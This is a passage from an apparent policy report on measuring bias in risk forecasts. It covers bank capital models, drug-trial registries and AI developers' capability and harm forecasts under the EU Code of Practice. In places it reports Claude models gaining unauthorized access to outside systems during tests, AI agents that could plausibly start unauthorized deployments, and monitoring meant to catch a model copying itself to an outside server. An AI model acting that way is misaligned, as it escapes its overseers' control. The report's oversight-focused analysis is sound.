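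Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. On average, a bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower stated default probabilities that were 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. A bank with little capital might just be more relaxed about risk in general, so Plosser and Santos also followed individual banks over time. A bank's estimates still fell when its capital ratio fell, which a fixed attitude to risk would not easily explain. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, so those estimates seem to have contained less of what the banks knew.

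None of this shows whether the estimates were too low in absolute terms, since a bias that all fifteen banks shared would cancel out of the comparison. Plosser and Santos say they measured bias relative to other banks, not accuracy in predicting defaults. They could not name the banks because of confidentiality. They worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and an outsider would have had no access to the data.

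Researchers in Germany also had data on outcomes. The central bank's credit register covers loans of at least €1.5 million, and since 2008 banks have had to enter the default probability they assign to each borrower. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these probabilities with actual borrower defaults at the 45 banks that had permission to set capital requirements with their own risk models.

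Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had both approved portfolios and portfolios awaiting approval. The bank estimated default probabilities the same way in both, but a lower estimate reduced the capital it had to hold only in the approved portfolios. Behn and colleagues could therefore use the portfolios awaiting approval as a comparison group within each bank.

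| Loans in 2008–2012 | Average stated default probability | Actual default rate, by year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected capital | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Estimate did not affect capital | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% |

Banks' estimates of default probability were too low in all five years, through a downturn and a recovery, when they affected the banks' capital requirements. The other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The borrowers in the two groups might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks reported default probabilities 22% to 29% lower when the figure affected their capital requirements. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

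The data gave some clues about motive. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the new rules began, and banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when supervisors approved a portfolio. This suggests that the rules gradually changed how banks used their models and whom they lent to, rather than prompting them to revise existing estimates. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, 8.8% against 7.9% on average, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The register did not include interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

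More recent European figures show the opposite pattern. The European Banking Authority's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) compares banks' default probabilities with average default rates over ten years. The probabilities are higher on average for every type of loan. This doesn't refute the German result, which concerned an earlier period and compared estimates for the same borrowers. European regulators have since spent years tightening the rules for these models, and banks now add a safety margin to their estimates. Still, the newer figures suggest that a bias found in one period may not last.

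An average can also hide banks that are still too optimistic. National supervisors judged that about 10% to 13% of the estimates they assessed in several types of portfolio were unjustifiably low, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%.

### Identical portfolios

Banks' real loans and trades differ, which makes it hard to tell whether banks judge risk differently or face different risks. To avoid this problem for trading, the European Banking Authority (EBA) describes a set of imaginary holdings each year, and every EU bank that uses its own models for trading risk must calculate how risky they are. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks and test portfolios built from 105 financial instruments.

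The EBA measures disagreement among banks given the same portfolios by comparing the bank a quarter of the way up the ranking with the bank three quarters of the way up. If they report €86,000 and €114,000, the dispersion is the difference divided by the sum, 28/200, or 14%, which was the average for ordinary VaR. The average was 27% for stressed VaR, which banks calculate from a past period of market turmoil. For the incremental risk charge, a more complex measure of losses from defaults and downgrades, it was 43%, a level at which the higher figure is about two and a half times the lower.

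Some of the disagreement came from how the question was specified. Before estimating any risk, banks report what each instrument is currently worth, and in 2024 their valuations of currency instruments had a dispersion of 19%. The EBA then clarified how to record one type of currency contract, and the figure fell to 3%. Without these valuations, differences in how banks read the instructions could have been mistaken for differences in how they judged risk. Banks may also choose which period of market turmoil to use for stressed VaR, and the EBA found less disagreement among banks that chose the same period.

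Having banks model identical portfolios is an excellent way to find unusual banks, but banks can agree and still be wrong. The dispersion of ordinary VaR fell from 27% in 2021 to 14% in 2025. Banks may have improved their models, or they may have learned what other banks report. Plosser and Santos had warned of the second possibility, comparing it to a beauty contest in which each judge votes for the face they expect the other judges to prefer. A regulator that publishes only the spread can't tell which happened. The exercise also suits small banks less well because they may never trade the instruments in the test, so the EBA has included simpler ones since 2019.

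### Clinical trials: a list that includes the failures

A drug trial can measure many outcomes, and if researchers choose afterwards which one to emphasize, they can often find one that looks like success. Trial registries were meant to prevent this. Researchers record a trial in a public database, ideally before it begins, and state its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for many trials.

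In a 2009 *JAMA* article, Mathieu and colleagues looked for the registry entries of 323 published trials in three fields of medicine. Only 147 trials had an entry that was made before the trial ended and stated a clear primary outcome. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcome differed from the registered one. The direction of the change was clear in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. The other 176 trials could not be checked because the researchers had registered them late, vaguely or not at all.

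The files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reveal trials that never led to an article, which comparing articles with registry entries can't do. The agency receives the plans and results of the trials that companies run to get a drug approved. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Turner and colleagues used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and three were published as failures or doubtful results. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

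Each published article might have looked fine to a careful reader. Researchers could measure the bias only because the FDA had a list of trials that included them regardless of their results.

Companies and universities don't always obey reporting rules, but a registry lets outsiders count the missing results. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre identified 4,209 trials whose results were legally due on the American registry. The people responsible had reported results on time for about 41% of these trials, and on time or late for about 64%.

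### Predictions too vague to test

Developers of large building and mining projects in many countries must publish an environmental impact statement predicting the damage. Buckley audited Australia's in 1991 and found that only about 3% of up to 1,000 statements had testable predictions and the monitoring data to test them. Often the mandate produced neither. A developer could meet the duty to discuss water by predicting "minor effects on water quality", which nobody could later show to be wrong. A prediction that salt in the river will stay below a given concentration at a given place can be tested, provided that somebody measures the salt.

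Intelligence agencies also tend to express probabilities in words such as "likely", but analysts in one Canadian unit attached numbers to their forecasts, so Mandel and Barnes (2014, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) could check 1,514 of them against events. The analysts did very well. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning they stated probabilities too close to 50%.

The average signed error can miss such a fault, because errors at high and low probabilities cancel out. Mandel and Barnes found it because they had enough numerical forecasts to examine each level of probability separately, and they showed that a simple statistical adjustment would remove much of it. With only verbal forecasts, they would first have had to guess what each analyst meant by "likely". Their data came from a single organization, so we can't tell from them whether other agencies have the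 same fault.

### What the useful records share, and how AI differs

The financial records differ in whether companies estimate the same thing and whether researchers can compare the estimates with outcomes. These differences determine which biases researchers can measure.

| Record | Same thing estimated? | Compared with outcomes? | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule P | No, each insurer's own claims | Yes, over several years | Bias of the industry and of each insurer |
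| VaR and daily profits | No, but the same 1% probability | Yes, the next day | Bias of the industry and of each bank |
| Shared American loans | Yes | No | Differences between banks |
| German credit register | Yes, for companies with several lenders | Yes, within a year | Both, and the effect of incentives |
| EBA test portfolios | Yes | No | Differences between banks |

The German register was the most informative because it had both properties and because the same banks also made estimates that didn't affect their capital. Few mandates will produce such a comparison group by accident. Most of the other advantages are easy to write into a form. For example, insurers can't overwrite an old estimate when they file a new one, trial registries keep the date of each entry, and the FDA's files include failed trials.

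Access to the records was less satisfactory. Several of the banking studies depended on confidential data at a central bank. Pérignon and colleagues had no such data and had to measure published graphs instead. Because the graphs were public, they could name the banks, which Plosser and Santos could not do.

A mandate for AI developers could copy these features, but it would produce less data. Having only about a dozen companies would not by itself prevent a similar study, since the Canadian study needed only six banks. But each bank produced a forecast and an outcome every trading day, whereas an AI developer may release a few major models a year, and the worst harms may never happen. Regulators would have to ask about smaller, more frequent events to get a comparable number of outcomes.

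AI also changes faster than most of what insurers and banks forecast. An insurer that waits ten years to learn what its 2016 accidents cost can still learn something useful about how it estimates car crashes. A ten-year-old error about what a language model could do would probably reflect methods and staff that the developer no longer has. In 2007, banks' estimates failed when conditions changed, even though the banks had years of daily data. Adjusting the estimates based on the calm years would have made the failure worse, because the banks would have lowered their VaR just before the crisis.

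Outcomes are also harder to observe in AI than in lending. A borrower's lenders all use the same definition of default and soon learn when it stops paying, but a model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone tests for it. The test result also depends on how hard the testers try. Developers often run these tests themselves, so they would be judging whether their own forecasts came true.

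## Forecasts of when models will reach new capability levels

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have already reached (Safety and Security chapter, Measure 1.1(2)(c)). They must also justify each estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

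Signatories estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having such a model, but the wording leaves open which date to give. It could mean the date by which the model will more likely than not exist, or the earliest date a careful planner should prepare for. A developer that sees a 10% chance of arrival within 12 months and a 50% chance within 18 could fairly give either figure. If the model then arrives in month 15, one answer is three months too early and the other three months too late, although both are based on the same forecast. To "have" a model is also vague, since it could mean that training has finished, that testing has finished or that customers can use it.

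A forecast's stated assumptions may help researchers understand why it was wrong, but only if someone can check them. If a developer assumed that its computing budget would double, researchers can check whether it did, and so tell whether the developer misjudged its budget or the pace of progress. A developer that assumed "no major breakthroughs" could excuse any forecast that a capability beat by claiming a breakthrough had occurred, because the term is too vague to check.

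Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after putting a model on the market. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Researchers could therefore date a forecast, but the changelog need not show the old estimate next to the new one, whereas Schedule P requires insurers to do so. The AI Office could compare the estimates itself, because it receives an unredacted copy of every version within five business days. Samwald and colleagues say that the office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". That is reasonable for business plans, but the office would have to score each forecast as first filed, because a developer could otherwise make any forecast look accurate by correcting it a week before the model arrives.

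### What developers have published

METR's sample framework has blanks where the developer enters the probability that it will pass its current highest tier within a given number of months, followed by the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for when that will happen. The 10th percentile is the time by which the developer sees a 10% chance that it will have passed that tier.

In practice, companies disclose less in their published frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU, defines tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but gives no dates for reaching them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has sections on capability levels, safeguards, governance and updates, but none on timelines. xAI (2026) lists "forecasting of general trends" among its ways of gathering information but gives no forecast where it explains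 how it analyses and accepts risks. All three companies have signed the chapter, so the estimates may be in fuller versions that they send only to the AI Office.

Google makes an implicit forecast when it sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before Google next assesses it. To set one, Google's staff must estimate how much a model could improve between assessments. Google says it may adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the safety buffer. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Google describes the method without giving the rate of improvement it expects.

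### What each format allows researchers to score

A hypothetical developer, Alder, files a forecast on 1 January 2027 of when it will reach a capability tier from METR's sample framework. Reaching the tier requires a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Alder reaches it ten months later, on 1 November 2027.

If Alder had written "within the next few model generations", researchers could not score the forecast, because Alder decides what counts as a generation and almost no arrival date would contradict the forecast.

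"Between January 2028 and July 2029" is better, because the model arrived two months before the range began, so we can tell the forecast was wrong. But Alder didn't say how likely it thought the range was to be correct. Ten misses in 20 such forecasts would mean Alder's ranges were about right if it gave each one a 50% chance of being correct, but much too narrow if it gave each one 90%.

If Alder had called the same dates an 80% range, researchers could test its coverage, the share of ranges that contain the actual date. Four misses in 20 forecasts would be normal. If the forecasts are independent and the ranges really are 80% ranges, 10 or more misses would happen by luck only about 1 time in 400. If Alder also leaves a 10% chance on each side, about two models should arrive before their range and two after it, so eight early arrivals and two late ones would suggest that Alder's dates are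 too late.

Coverage is easy to manipulate, though. A developer could make eight ranges very wide and two very narrow and get exactly 80%. A standard remedy is the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss, and lower scores are better. Alder's range is 18 months wide and missed by two months, so it scores 18 + 10 × 2 = 38. A wider range, from September 2027 to January 2030, would have scored 28. If the model had arrived in July 2028 instead, the narrower range would have scored 18 and the wider one still 28. This scoring gives developers a reason to state the range they believe.

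A full distribution shows which date Alder considered its best guess, which even an 80% range doesn't reveal. If the median was 1 July 2028, the signed error is 18 − 10 = +8 months. A forecast that is too late has a positive error when expressed as a date but a negative error when expressed as a probability, because the matching probability is too low. Researchers can also check the rest of the distribution by asking at successive dates whether the model had arrived yet.

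| Date | Alder's probability of arrival by then | Had it arrived? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| 1 January 2028 | 10% | Yes | 0.810 |
| 1 July 2028 | 50% | Yes | 0.250 |
| 1 January 2029 | 75% | Yes | 0.063 |
| 1 July 2029 | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |
| 1 January 2030 | 96% | Yes | 0.002 |

Each squared error is a Brier score for one date. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared errors over every moment instead of every six months, which gives a result in months. If Alder's probabilities rise evenly between the dates in the table, it scores about 5.8. A developer that had named 1 July 2028 with complete certainty would score 8, because it missed by eight months. Alder does better because it allowed for the model coming sooner.

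The remaining format, a single row of the table, is a probability by a fixed date, such as "10% by 1 January 2028". If the capability arrives by then, the signed error is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, which researchers can average with other errors as they would for any yes-or-no question. Everyone knows in advance when the forecast will be resolved, but researchers lose the timing, because an arrival in February 2027 counts the same as one in December 2027, and an arrival on 2 January 2028 counts as no arrival.

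A form could get most of the benefit of both by asking for probabilities at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. METR's percentiles contain similar information but are harder to pool, because one developer's 10th percentile might fall in month 5 and another's in month 20. With fixed dates, researchers could score every developer's forecasts on the same dates.

### Forecasts that are still open

Some developers will not yet have reached the capability tiers they made forecasts for when researchers do their study. Suppose five developers each gave a median forecast of 18 months, and researchers check the results 18 months later. Three developers have reached their tiers, after 8, 10 and 12 months. Averaging only those three gives an error of +8 months, which looks like a serious bias towards late dates. But if the other two reach their tiers in months 26 and 34, the average for all five is 18 months, so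 the average error is zero.

Forecasts resolve sooner when a capability arrives early, so a study that drops unresolved forecasts will make developers seem to expect progress later than it comes. Counting each forecast only after the developer's median date has passed creates the opposite bias, because forecasts with the nearest dates come due first and are more likely to be too early.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which takes account of cases where the event has not happened yet. Suppose developers filed six forecasts two years ago and six more one year ago. Within a year of filing, models had reached the forecast capability level for two of the older forecasts and one of the newer ones. That is 3 of 12, so 75% were still open after a year. Of the four older forecasts still open, two resolved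 in the second year, so 50% stayed open. The estimated share still open after two years is therefore 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5%, so an estimated 62.5% resolve within two years. Researchers can compare this with the average probability that developers gave for that period. Dividing the five resolved forecasts by all 12 would give only 42%, because it would count the newer forecasts that are still open as unresolved at two years, when they have a year still to run.

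This method assumes that newer forecasts will resolve at about the same rate as older ones, which is doubtful if progress is accelerating. It also assumes that forecasts don't disappear for reasons related to the outcome. If developers withdraw or rewrite a tier just as a model approaches it, the data will omit capabilities that arrived early, and survival analysis cannot restore them.

### Tiers that differ and tiers that change

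Developers' tiers for cyberattacks differ as much as their tiers for biological weapons. OpenAI has three cyber tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and Tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google has a single critical level for cyberattacks, defined by the additional harm a model would be expected to cause.

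Identical tiers would not be enough to make forecasts comparable, because the EU Code asks each developer about the next tier it has yet to reach. If Alder and a weaker rival both used OpenAI's tiers, and Alder already had a Tier 2 model while the rival was at Tier 1, Alder would forecast Tier 3 and the rival would forecast Tier 2. Both might say "18 months" and mean very different advances. Comparisons between leading and lagging developers are therefore confounded, because the two groups are forecasting different steps.

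Developers may have nothing to forecast for some risks, because Measure 1.1(2)(c) covers only risks with tiers. OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it prefers to address by monitoring how people use its models. Google has one tier, which it calls exploratory. Based on their published frameworks, only Google would have to give an estimate for manipulation.

Tiers can also change before anyone reaches them. The blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the framework's four versions to May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, an average gap of about eight months. At that pace, the tiers could change twice during an 18-month forecast. The April 2026 version added "tracked" capability levels for risks that appear below the critical ones. A model that was below every level in March could have been at one in April without any change in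 its abilities, and the meaning of "the highest tier already reached" would have changed.

If a developer revises a capability threshold, researchers can still score forecasts about the old one as long as the developer keeps the old definition and continues to test against it. This could require running an outdated test for another year or two, which costs money and may seem pointless to the people who replaced it. For a forecast about a test score, though, the expense should be modest compared with the value of knowing the outcome. The reasons for revising a threshold also matter, but a forecast needs a fixed target even if the revision was justified.

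### Developers who forecast, train and test

Alder forecasts the date, decides when to train the model and runs the test used to check the forecast. If it finishes training on 1 November 2027 but doesn't fully test the model until 1 March 2028, shortly before release, the recorded error falls from eight months to four. Google's rules allow such a gap because Google promises a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release rather than at the end of training, though it may run lighter tests earlier.

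Test scores alone may not determine whether a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI sets score levels in advance, but its finding that a model has reached a tier "also reflects a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. xAI also makes an overall judgment, which takes into account how reliable the tests were. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, since a high score can be misleading, but it gives developers some influence over whether their own forecasts are judged correct.

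Caution can also distort the record, because a developer that errs on the side of safety could look like a worse forecaster than one that doesn't. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Suppose Alder did this in November 2027, and later research showed that its models reached the tier in May 2028. Its forecast of July 2028 would look eight months late when it was only two months late.

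A developer can also make its own forecast come true. Alder could postpone a training run to match its forecast date, and its accuracy would then reflect control over the schedule rather than foresight. Researchers could detect some of this if developers reported separate dates for the end of training, the first full test and the finding that a model had reached a tier, because those dates would show any long gap before the test. Researchers would still not know how soon Alder could have trained the model, so they also need forecasts of events that no single developer controls.

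### The proposal for an industry estimate

The companies that signed the Code discussed a similar idea on 27 March 2026, at the third meeting of their Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Forecasting Research Institute presented an approach in which signatories would answer the same questions twice a year, and an organizer would anonymise the answers and combine them into an industry estimate. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, participants considered producing such an estimate, updating it regularly and using it in risk assessments, and they expected further work on the methods.

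The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses but doesn't mention the industry estimate. Under these clauses, a developer could proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants developers to use them only in exceptional circumstances. The clauses matter for forecasting because one release could lead several developers to speed up, so that they all reach new capability levels earlier than they had forecast.

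Asking every developer the same questions would remove the problem of mismatched tiers, and anonymity would do little harm to measurements of industry-wide bias. Suppose six developers give probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 40% that some company's model will pass a given test by a given date. The average is 25%. If the event happens, the error of the average is −0.75, which is also the average of the six individual errors. The two are equal for any set of answers, as long as the industry estimate is a simple average. If the organizer published a median instead, researchers could still test it for bias, but the result might differ from the bias of the typical company.

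Asking twice a year would also produce more evidence. In the earlier example of a 12-point gap, eight new questions a year for six years gave 48 events, and the gap was 1.8 standard errors. Eight new questions every six months would give 96 events over the same six years, and the same gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. The gain would be smaller if questions from consecutive rounds covered overlapping periods, because one breakthrough could settle questions in both rounds.

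However, the industry average would make the developers look slightly more accurate than they are. In the example above, the industry average has a Brier score of 0.563, while the six developers' own scores average 0.574. The difference comes from disagreement between the developers, so publishing the variance of their answers would let researchers correct for it.

Researchers could not use an industry average to compare developers. Three leading companies, which see their own unreleased models, might have an average error of zero, while three lagging companies state probabilities that are 24 points too low. The industry's average error would be −12 points, the same as if all six were 12 points too low. A regulator who added 12 points to everyone's forecasts would make the leaders 12 points too high and leave the laggards 12 points too low. The average would not reveal this difference, however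 many years of data it covered. Separate averages for leaders and laggards would reveal it, but with only three companies in a group, two of them together could work out the third's answer by subtracting their own.

Changes in membership would also distort the average. If the developer that answered 10% left the group, the average would rise from 25% to 28% even if no other developer changed its forecast. A researcher might mistake this for new concern about AI progress. If the organizer kept a confidential record of each developer's answers under a stable code, it could tell whether the membership or the forecasts had changed, even if outsiders saw only the average.

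*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are unlikely to make models advanced enough for that chapter to apply. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. An industry estimate would therefore measure only the signatories' bias, and companies that declined to sign may well see the risks differently.

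The estimate could also influence the forecasts it summarizes. The Code allows developers to rely on aggregate forecasts, so a company with little confidence in its own view might copy the last industry figure into its framework. If several companies did this, they would appear to agree, as banks might when they know one another's answers for the test portfolios, but their agreement would add no evidence that the figure was right. Asking new questions in each round would help, because developers would have to answer before any industry figure existed.

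### How forecasts about AI have erred

The best evidence so far suggests that forecasters expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, most forecasters underestimated AI progress on all four questions about it. Superforecasters did worse than subject experts, so general forecasting skill evidently didn't prevent this error.

A regulator can't use those results to work out how many months to subtract from a developer's date. Converting an error in a probability into months is possible only if the forecaster also gave probabilities for other dates. Someone who gave a result a 10% chance by 2025 might have expected it in 2027 or in 2040, and the two would need very different corrections.

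Most of the forecasters were also judging the industry from outside, whereas Alder would be forecasting its own models. Its staff would know the results of unfinished training runs and how much computing power they had ordered. This should make their forecasts more accurate over a few months, but it may help less over two years, when progress depends on methods nobody has tried yet. Unlike a volunteer in a forecasting study, Alder has commercial reasons to slant its forecasts.

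Finally, all four questions concerned tests and competitions, where progress may be faster than in the abilities that define risk tiers. METR cautions that benchmark scores do not clearly map to a model's capacity for real-world harm. A model could beat every forecast on written biology questions and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. Developers that predict high test scores later than they occur might therefore forecast dangerous abilities correctly, or even too early. A common form should include both kinds of event, such as a score on a named hacking test and a successful attack on a realistic practice network, so that researchers can check whether the bias is the same for both.

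## Estimates of the probability and severity of harm

A model can reach a dangerous capability level without anyone using it to do damage, so signatories to the EU Code must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each severe risk. Measure 3.4 leaves the format almost entirely to them. Samwald and colleagues list a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution and "other adequate formats", and the developer may use words, numbers or both. The developer includes the estimates in the model report it sends to the AI Office before release.

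Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each estimate a 0.5% chance per year that criminals will use their model in a cyberattack that does about €3 billion of damage. Alder files the word "moderate". Birch files "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Cedar files "0.1–1%" and "€1–10 billion". All three entries follow the Code's examples, but a researcher can't tell from them that the developers agree. If all three later raise their estimates to 2%, Cedar will file a higher probability range, but Alder and Birch may well file the same words again.

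Even Cedar's numbers are ambiguous. The top of its range is ten times the bottom, and Measure 3.4 doesn't require developers to state a time period. A 0.5% yearly chance becomes about 2.5% over five years, so another developer with the same belief could report "1–5%" by using the five-year period. The estimate also depends on whether it includes safeguards. In the model report, developers must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model, but researchers can check only the estimate with safeguards, because it describes the model people will actually use.

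### The words developers choose

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, show how hard it is to track a verbal estimate over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of the model report for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to match the body of the report. In August, the company raised its rating to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. In a later model report, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity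 tests.

A researcher who coded only the summaries would have recorded a rise, a fall and another rise, although the first two came from an editing mistake. The August change was real, but outsiders can't tell, even from the phrase "greater uncertainty", whether it was from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 2%. If a developer had been sure that a probability was 0.01% and then came to think 0.01% and 1% equally likely, its average estimate would rise about fiftyfold, to 0.5%. A probability distribution would show this. The category was also renamed, from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), so the researcher would have to check that the two ratings cover the same events before comparing them.

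Sometimes one label covers two quantities. In February, Anthropic described the risk that AI will automate research and speed it up dangerously as "very low", and applied that label to both the risk its own systems add to everyone else's and the risk if all developers had similar models and practices. The second quantity could be several times the first. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" label. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can follow METR's objections, but they can't calculate how far apart the two organizations' estimates were.

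OpenAI makes precautionary tier decisions about safeguards without stating a probability of harm. METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies. These benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt. Outside assessors also use words instead of numerical probabilities. In its study of four companies' internal models, METR concluded that AI agents "plausibly" could start a small unauthorized deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026).

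The available numbers are hard to use. Anthropic gave a 50% or greater increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of how much harm sabotage could do, but that means little without a starting probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one employee's personal estimate for AI in general. That estimate doesn't contradict the company's estimate of "low", which concerns Anthropic's own current models.

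### Why a quiet record proves little

Suppose eight developers each state a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and five years pass without one. That makes 40 developer-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is (1 − r)^40, where r is the true yearly risk per developer.

| True yearly risk per developer | Expected catastrophes in 40 developer-years | Chance of none |
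|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as stated | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1%, ten times higher | 0.4 | 67% |
| 5%, fifty times higher | 2 | 13% |

A researcher who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely would finish the five years only 59% confident in the lower figure. Rejecting a true risk of 1% at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 developer-years without an incident. With eight developers, that is about 37 years, by which time today's models will be obsolete.

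A catastrophe would be more informative, because the chance of at least one in this period is over eight times as high at a true risk of 1% as at 0.1%. But the estimates are supposed to help prevent catastrophes, so waiting for one defeats the purpose. Developers also act on their estimates. If a company adds safeguards because it thinks its model is dangerous, and nothing then goes wrong, its original estimate may look exaggerated even if it was correct.

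### Splitting an estimate into steps

A developer can break a catastrophe into steps, some of which happen often enough to check. Suppose Alder estimates these probabilities for one year, each assuming that the steps above it have happened:

- Someone finds a reliable way around the model's filters: 60%.
- Alder fails to close the gap within a month: 20%.
- A capable criminal group exploits it: 5%.
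- The resulting attack does more than €1 billion of damage: 10%.

Multiplying these estimates gives 0.06%. Within a few years, researchers could learn how often people get around developers' filters and how quickly developers respond. If the true figures for those two steps were 90% and 40%, and Alder was right about the criminals and the damage, the total would triple to 0.18%.

Small biases in the same direction compound. If Alder understated all four steps by a fifth, its total would be only 41% of the true figure. Researchers who found a modest but consistent bias in the observable steps would have reason to worry about the total, but they couldn't be sure, because errors in the other steps might offset that bias. If criminals would exploit a gap only 1% of the time, the true total would be 0.036%, and Alder would have overstated the risk despite understating both observable steps.

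This method also can't correct for routes to disaster that the developer has missed. In February, Anthropic examined eight routes to sabotage and called them "sufficiently representative". Even perfect estimates for all eight would not show whether Anthropic had missed others.

Developers could build on their existing assessments. Anthropic split its August argument about misalignment into claims, graded with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It could give each claim a probability, but researchers shouldn't simply multiply these, because several of the claims are separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. In February, the company judged it "more likely than not" that its monitoring would detect a failed attempt by a model to copy itself to an outside server. Testers could check this by staging 100 such attempts. If monitoring detected only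 30, the judgement would look wrong, unless the staged attempts were harder to detect than real ones.

The EU Code requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If developers added a probability and a deadline to each condition, researchers would have a list of forecasts to check.

Splitting an estimate into parts may improve it. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that people estimate better this way than all at once, but cautions that the finding may not apply to AI.

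### Forecasting lesser events

Developers could also forecast serious incidents and safeguard failures, which are common enough to count. Suppose eight developers each answer six such questions a year for five years, giving an average probability of 20%, and 30% of the events happen. If the 240 outcomes are independent, the ten-point gap is about 3.9 standard errors. Outcomes from the same five years would provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the developers' estimates of catastrophe.

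Real incidents are not always independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. One partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, so the cases are statistically closer to one failure than to four.

The count also depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and reported three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A researcher resolving forecasts would have counted three incidents at the end of July and four in September. A developer that searches less will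 find fewer incidents, which makes its forecasts look too pessimistic. The resolution rule therefore has to specify the event, the search, and a date after which new discoveries don't count.

The question must also say what counts as one event. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Depending on the question's wording, that could count as a single failure, eleven months of failure or 133 million unprotected exchanges.

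Outsiders can answer the same questions as developers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about catastrophes, a smaller-scale AI harm event, and losses from cybercrime. If developers gave much lower probabilities than these forecasters, researchers would see the disagreement immediately, and the outcomes of the lesser events would later provide some evidence of which group's estimates were more accurate.

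A developer could forecast its own filter failures perfectly and still misjudge the chance of a pandemic, because it knows its own software far better than it knows what terrorists are planning.

### Rating the same scenario

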